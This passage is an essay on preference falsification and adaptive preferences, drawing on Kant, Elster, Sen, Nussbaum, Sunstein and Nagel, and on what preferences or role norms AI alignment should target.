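Immanuel Kant proposed a test that does not rely on the neighbours' opinions. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), he had an ideal, rational public in mind, and passing the test was necessary but not sufficient for a principle to be right. The fair-minded landlord could defend his wish to such a public even though his neighbours would shun him for it, but the prejudiced landlord presumably could not defend his.

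Nobody can consult an ideal public, so a developer would have to guess its verdicts. Kant's own examples depend on real power instead. He reasoned that a ruler with irresistible power could safely announce that he would execute rebels, while rebels could not announce their own principle without defeating its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, by this logic, a stronger despot could have more principles that pass the test.

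### When past pressure shaped the private preference

In all of these arguments, social pressure hides private preferences but doesn't change them. In a fable that Elster uses, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Anyone who took his preference at face value would see no harm in keeping the grapes from him, yet he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*, which people form by adjusting their wants to what seems possible.

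The economist Amartya Sen, whom Li cites, argued that people in deprived circumstances may learn to want little, which makes their satisfaction a poor measure of how well they live. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural India who expressed no anger about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. Sen and Nussbaum both proposed considering not only what people say they want but also what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy or take part in politics. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which abilities matter.

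Preference falsification can produce adaptive preferences too, since children who hear only praise for an institution may grow up wanting it. Suppose 70 of 100 women privately resent a rule that keeps them out of paid work, but all of them praise it in public. Among their 100 daughters, only 30 resent it. An anonymous survey would find a majority of the mothers against the rule but a majority of the daughters sincerely in favour of it. Anonymity protects respondents from pressure when they answer, but it doesn't undo the way earlier pressure shaped the daughters' preferences.

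A norm against something can also make people want it. Elster discusses people who want something because they can't have it. If a developer uncovered such a wish and tried to satisfy it, the wish might disappear.

Discarding every preference that social pressure helped to form would be a mistake. Elster separates whether a preference is autonomous, meaning that it was not shaped by irrelevant causes such as conformity, from whether it is moral. Conformity can lead people to want admirable things, and he sees no way to rule out autonomous spite. In the egalitarian town, the landlords' children might sincerely believe in equality because their parents pretended to. Few people would want a developer to remove that belief to find out what the children would otherwise have wanted. Elster also admits that he cannot give a positive definition of autonomy. Upbringing shapes everyone's preferences,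 so there may be none free of social influence to recover.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts more weight on the conditions in which people formed their preferences. According to *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, he thinks a democracy may depart from private preferences that have adapted to unjust conditions. It may also do so to act on considered collective judgements, or to prevent choices that damage a person's welfare over a lifetime. On the first ground, a government could discount the daughters' support for the rule without doubting their sincerity, but it would first have to decide that the rule was unjust.

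### Reasons to leave private wishes alone

Even if a private wish is genuine and harmless, a person may have good reason to keep it to herself. In a 1998 essay, *Concealment and Exposure*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended leaving things unsaid. Two colleagues who dislike each other, and know it, may work together well until one of them says so and both have to respond. Nagel thought that reticence prevents needless conflict and protects an inner life that would be damaged by constant exposure. He didn't consider ordinary politeness dishonest, because people generally know the conventions.

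If he is right, developers should not try to eliminate all preference falsification. A wedding guest who praises a bad meal falsifies her preference, but an assistant that helped her write a frank thank-you letter would help nobody.

Anonymity doesn't fully answer Nagel's concern. *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* distinguishes between fearing how others will use information and wanting to conceal it for its own sake. Most people would be embarrassed if a stranger saw them naked, even if nothing came of it. An assistant that inferred from years of messages that a user despised her brother might likewise intrude on her, even if it never told anyone.

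The same reticence can protect people who benefit from silence, such as a manager whose staff are too polite to say that the ward is unsafe. Nagel's defence of reticence is stronger for feelings that others can safely ignore than for problems that a group has to solve together. Researchers can study such problems without exposing any individual's thoughts, for example with a list experiment among the nurses.

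### Informed preferences and the norms of a role

A model could instead aim at what people would want if they were well informed and had thought carefully. This would help with a landlord who turns away members of the minority only because he wrongly believes they don't pay their rent. But nobody can observe these preferences directly, and someone has to choose what information people get and decide when they have thought long enough. Different procedures could also produce different answers, as the AI interviews about immigration and tariffs suggest. People whose preferences have adapted to injustice would start their reflection from those preferences.

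Well-informed people may still disagree. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) notes that theories that make moral facts depend on what a community of ideal advisers would want still need a way to combine the advisers' preferences.

Goodin thinks overriding people's preferences is less worrying when they will eventually be grateful for it, because voters can hold officials to account afterwards. This safeguard is weaker for an AI assistant, because a system that talks to someone every day can help produce that gratitude.

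*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that the target should be the standards appropriate to an AI system's role instead of people's preferences, and that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. On this view, much existing training already works this way. An annotator who judges whether an answer is harmless is applying a standard, not reporting what she would like as a user, so her judgement is evidence about the standard.

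A tenant-selection system trained to meet a standard of fair letting would treat applicants equally in both towns. But someone has to set that standard, and letting agents in the first town might consider it good practice to turn the minority away. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal therefore still depends on a way to criticise the norms of a role.

It would also be vulnerable to pluralistic ignorance, because annotators judging what is acceptable may be wrong about what other people accept. Comparing anonymous and observed ratings would still be useful, because a norm that people abandon when nobody is watching may be sustained mainly by fear.

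Li largely agrees with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and extends their argument to groups. Nurses may learn to focus on caring for the whole patient and speaking up for her, and physicians on accurate diagnosis and treatment. Pooling their preferences would blur this difference, although both professions share principles such as respect for patients' autonomy. Li also discusses a proposal by Edelman and colleagues to record "thick" values, which include an explanation of why a value deserves to be a norm. A record of approval without reasons might reflect manipulation, addiction or an imbalance of power. Recording the reasons should help developers notice this, but people who falsify a preference often falsify their reasons for it too.

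Asking communities to state their own norms also takes time and organisation, and Li warns that it could worsen existing inequalities. The communities with the fewest resources might get the systems that serve them worst. Li cites research in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States proposed different rules for AI than developers did, so leaving such groups out would matter. Paying people to take part would help, but in a community under strong social pressure, the people most willing to speak for it may be those who benefit from that pressure.
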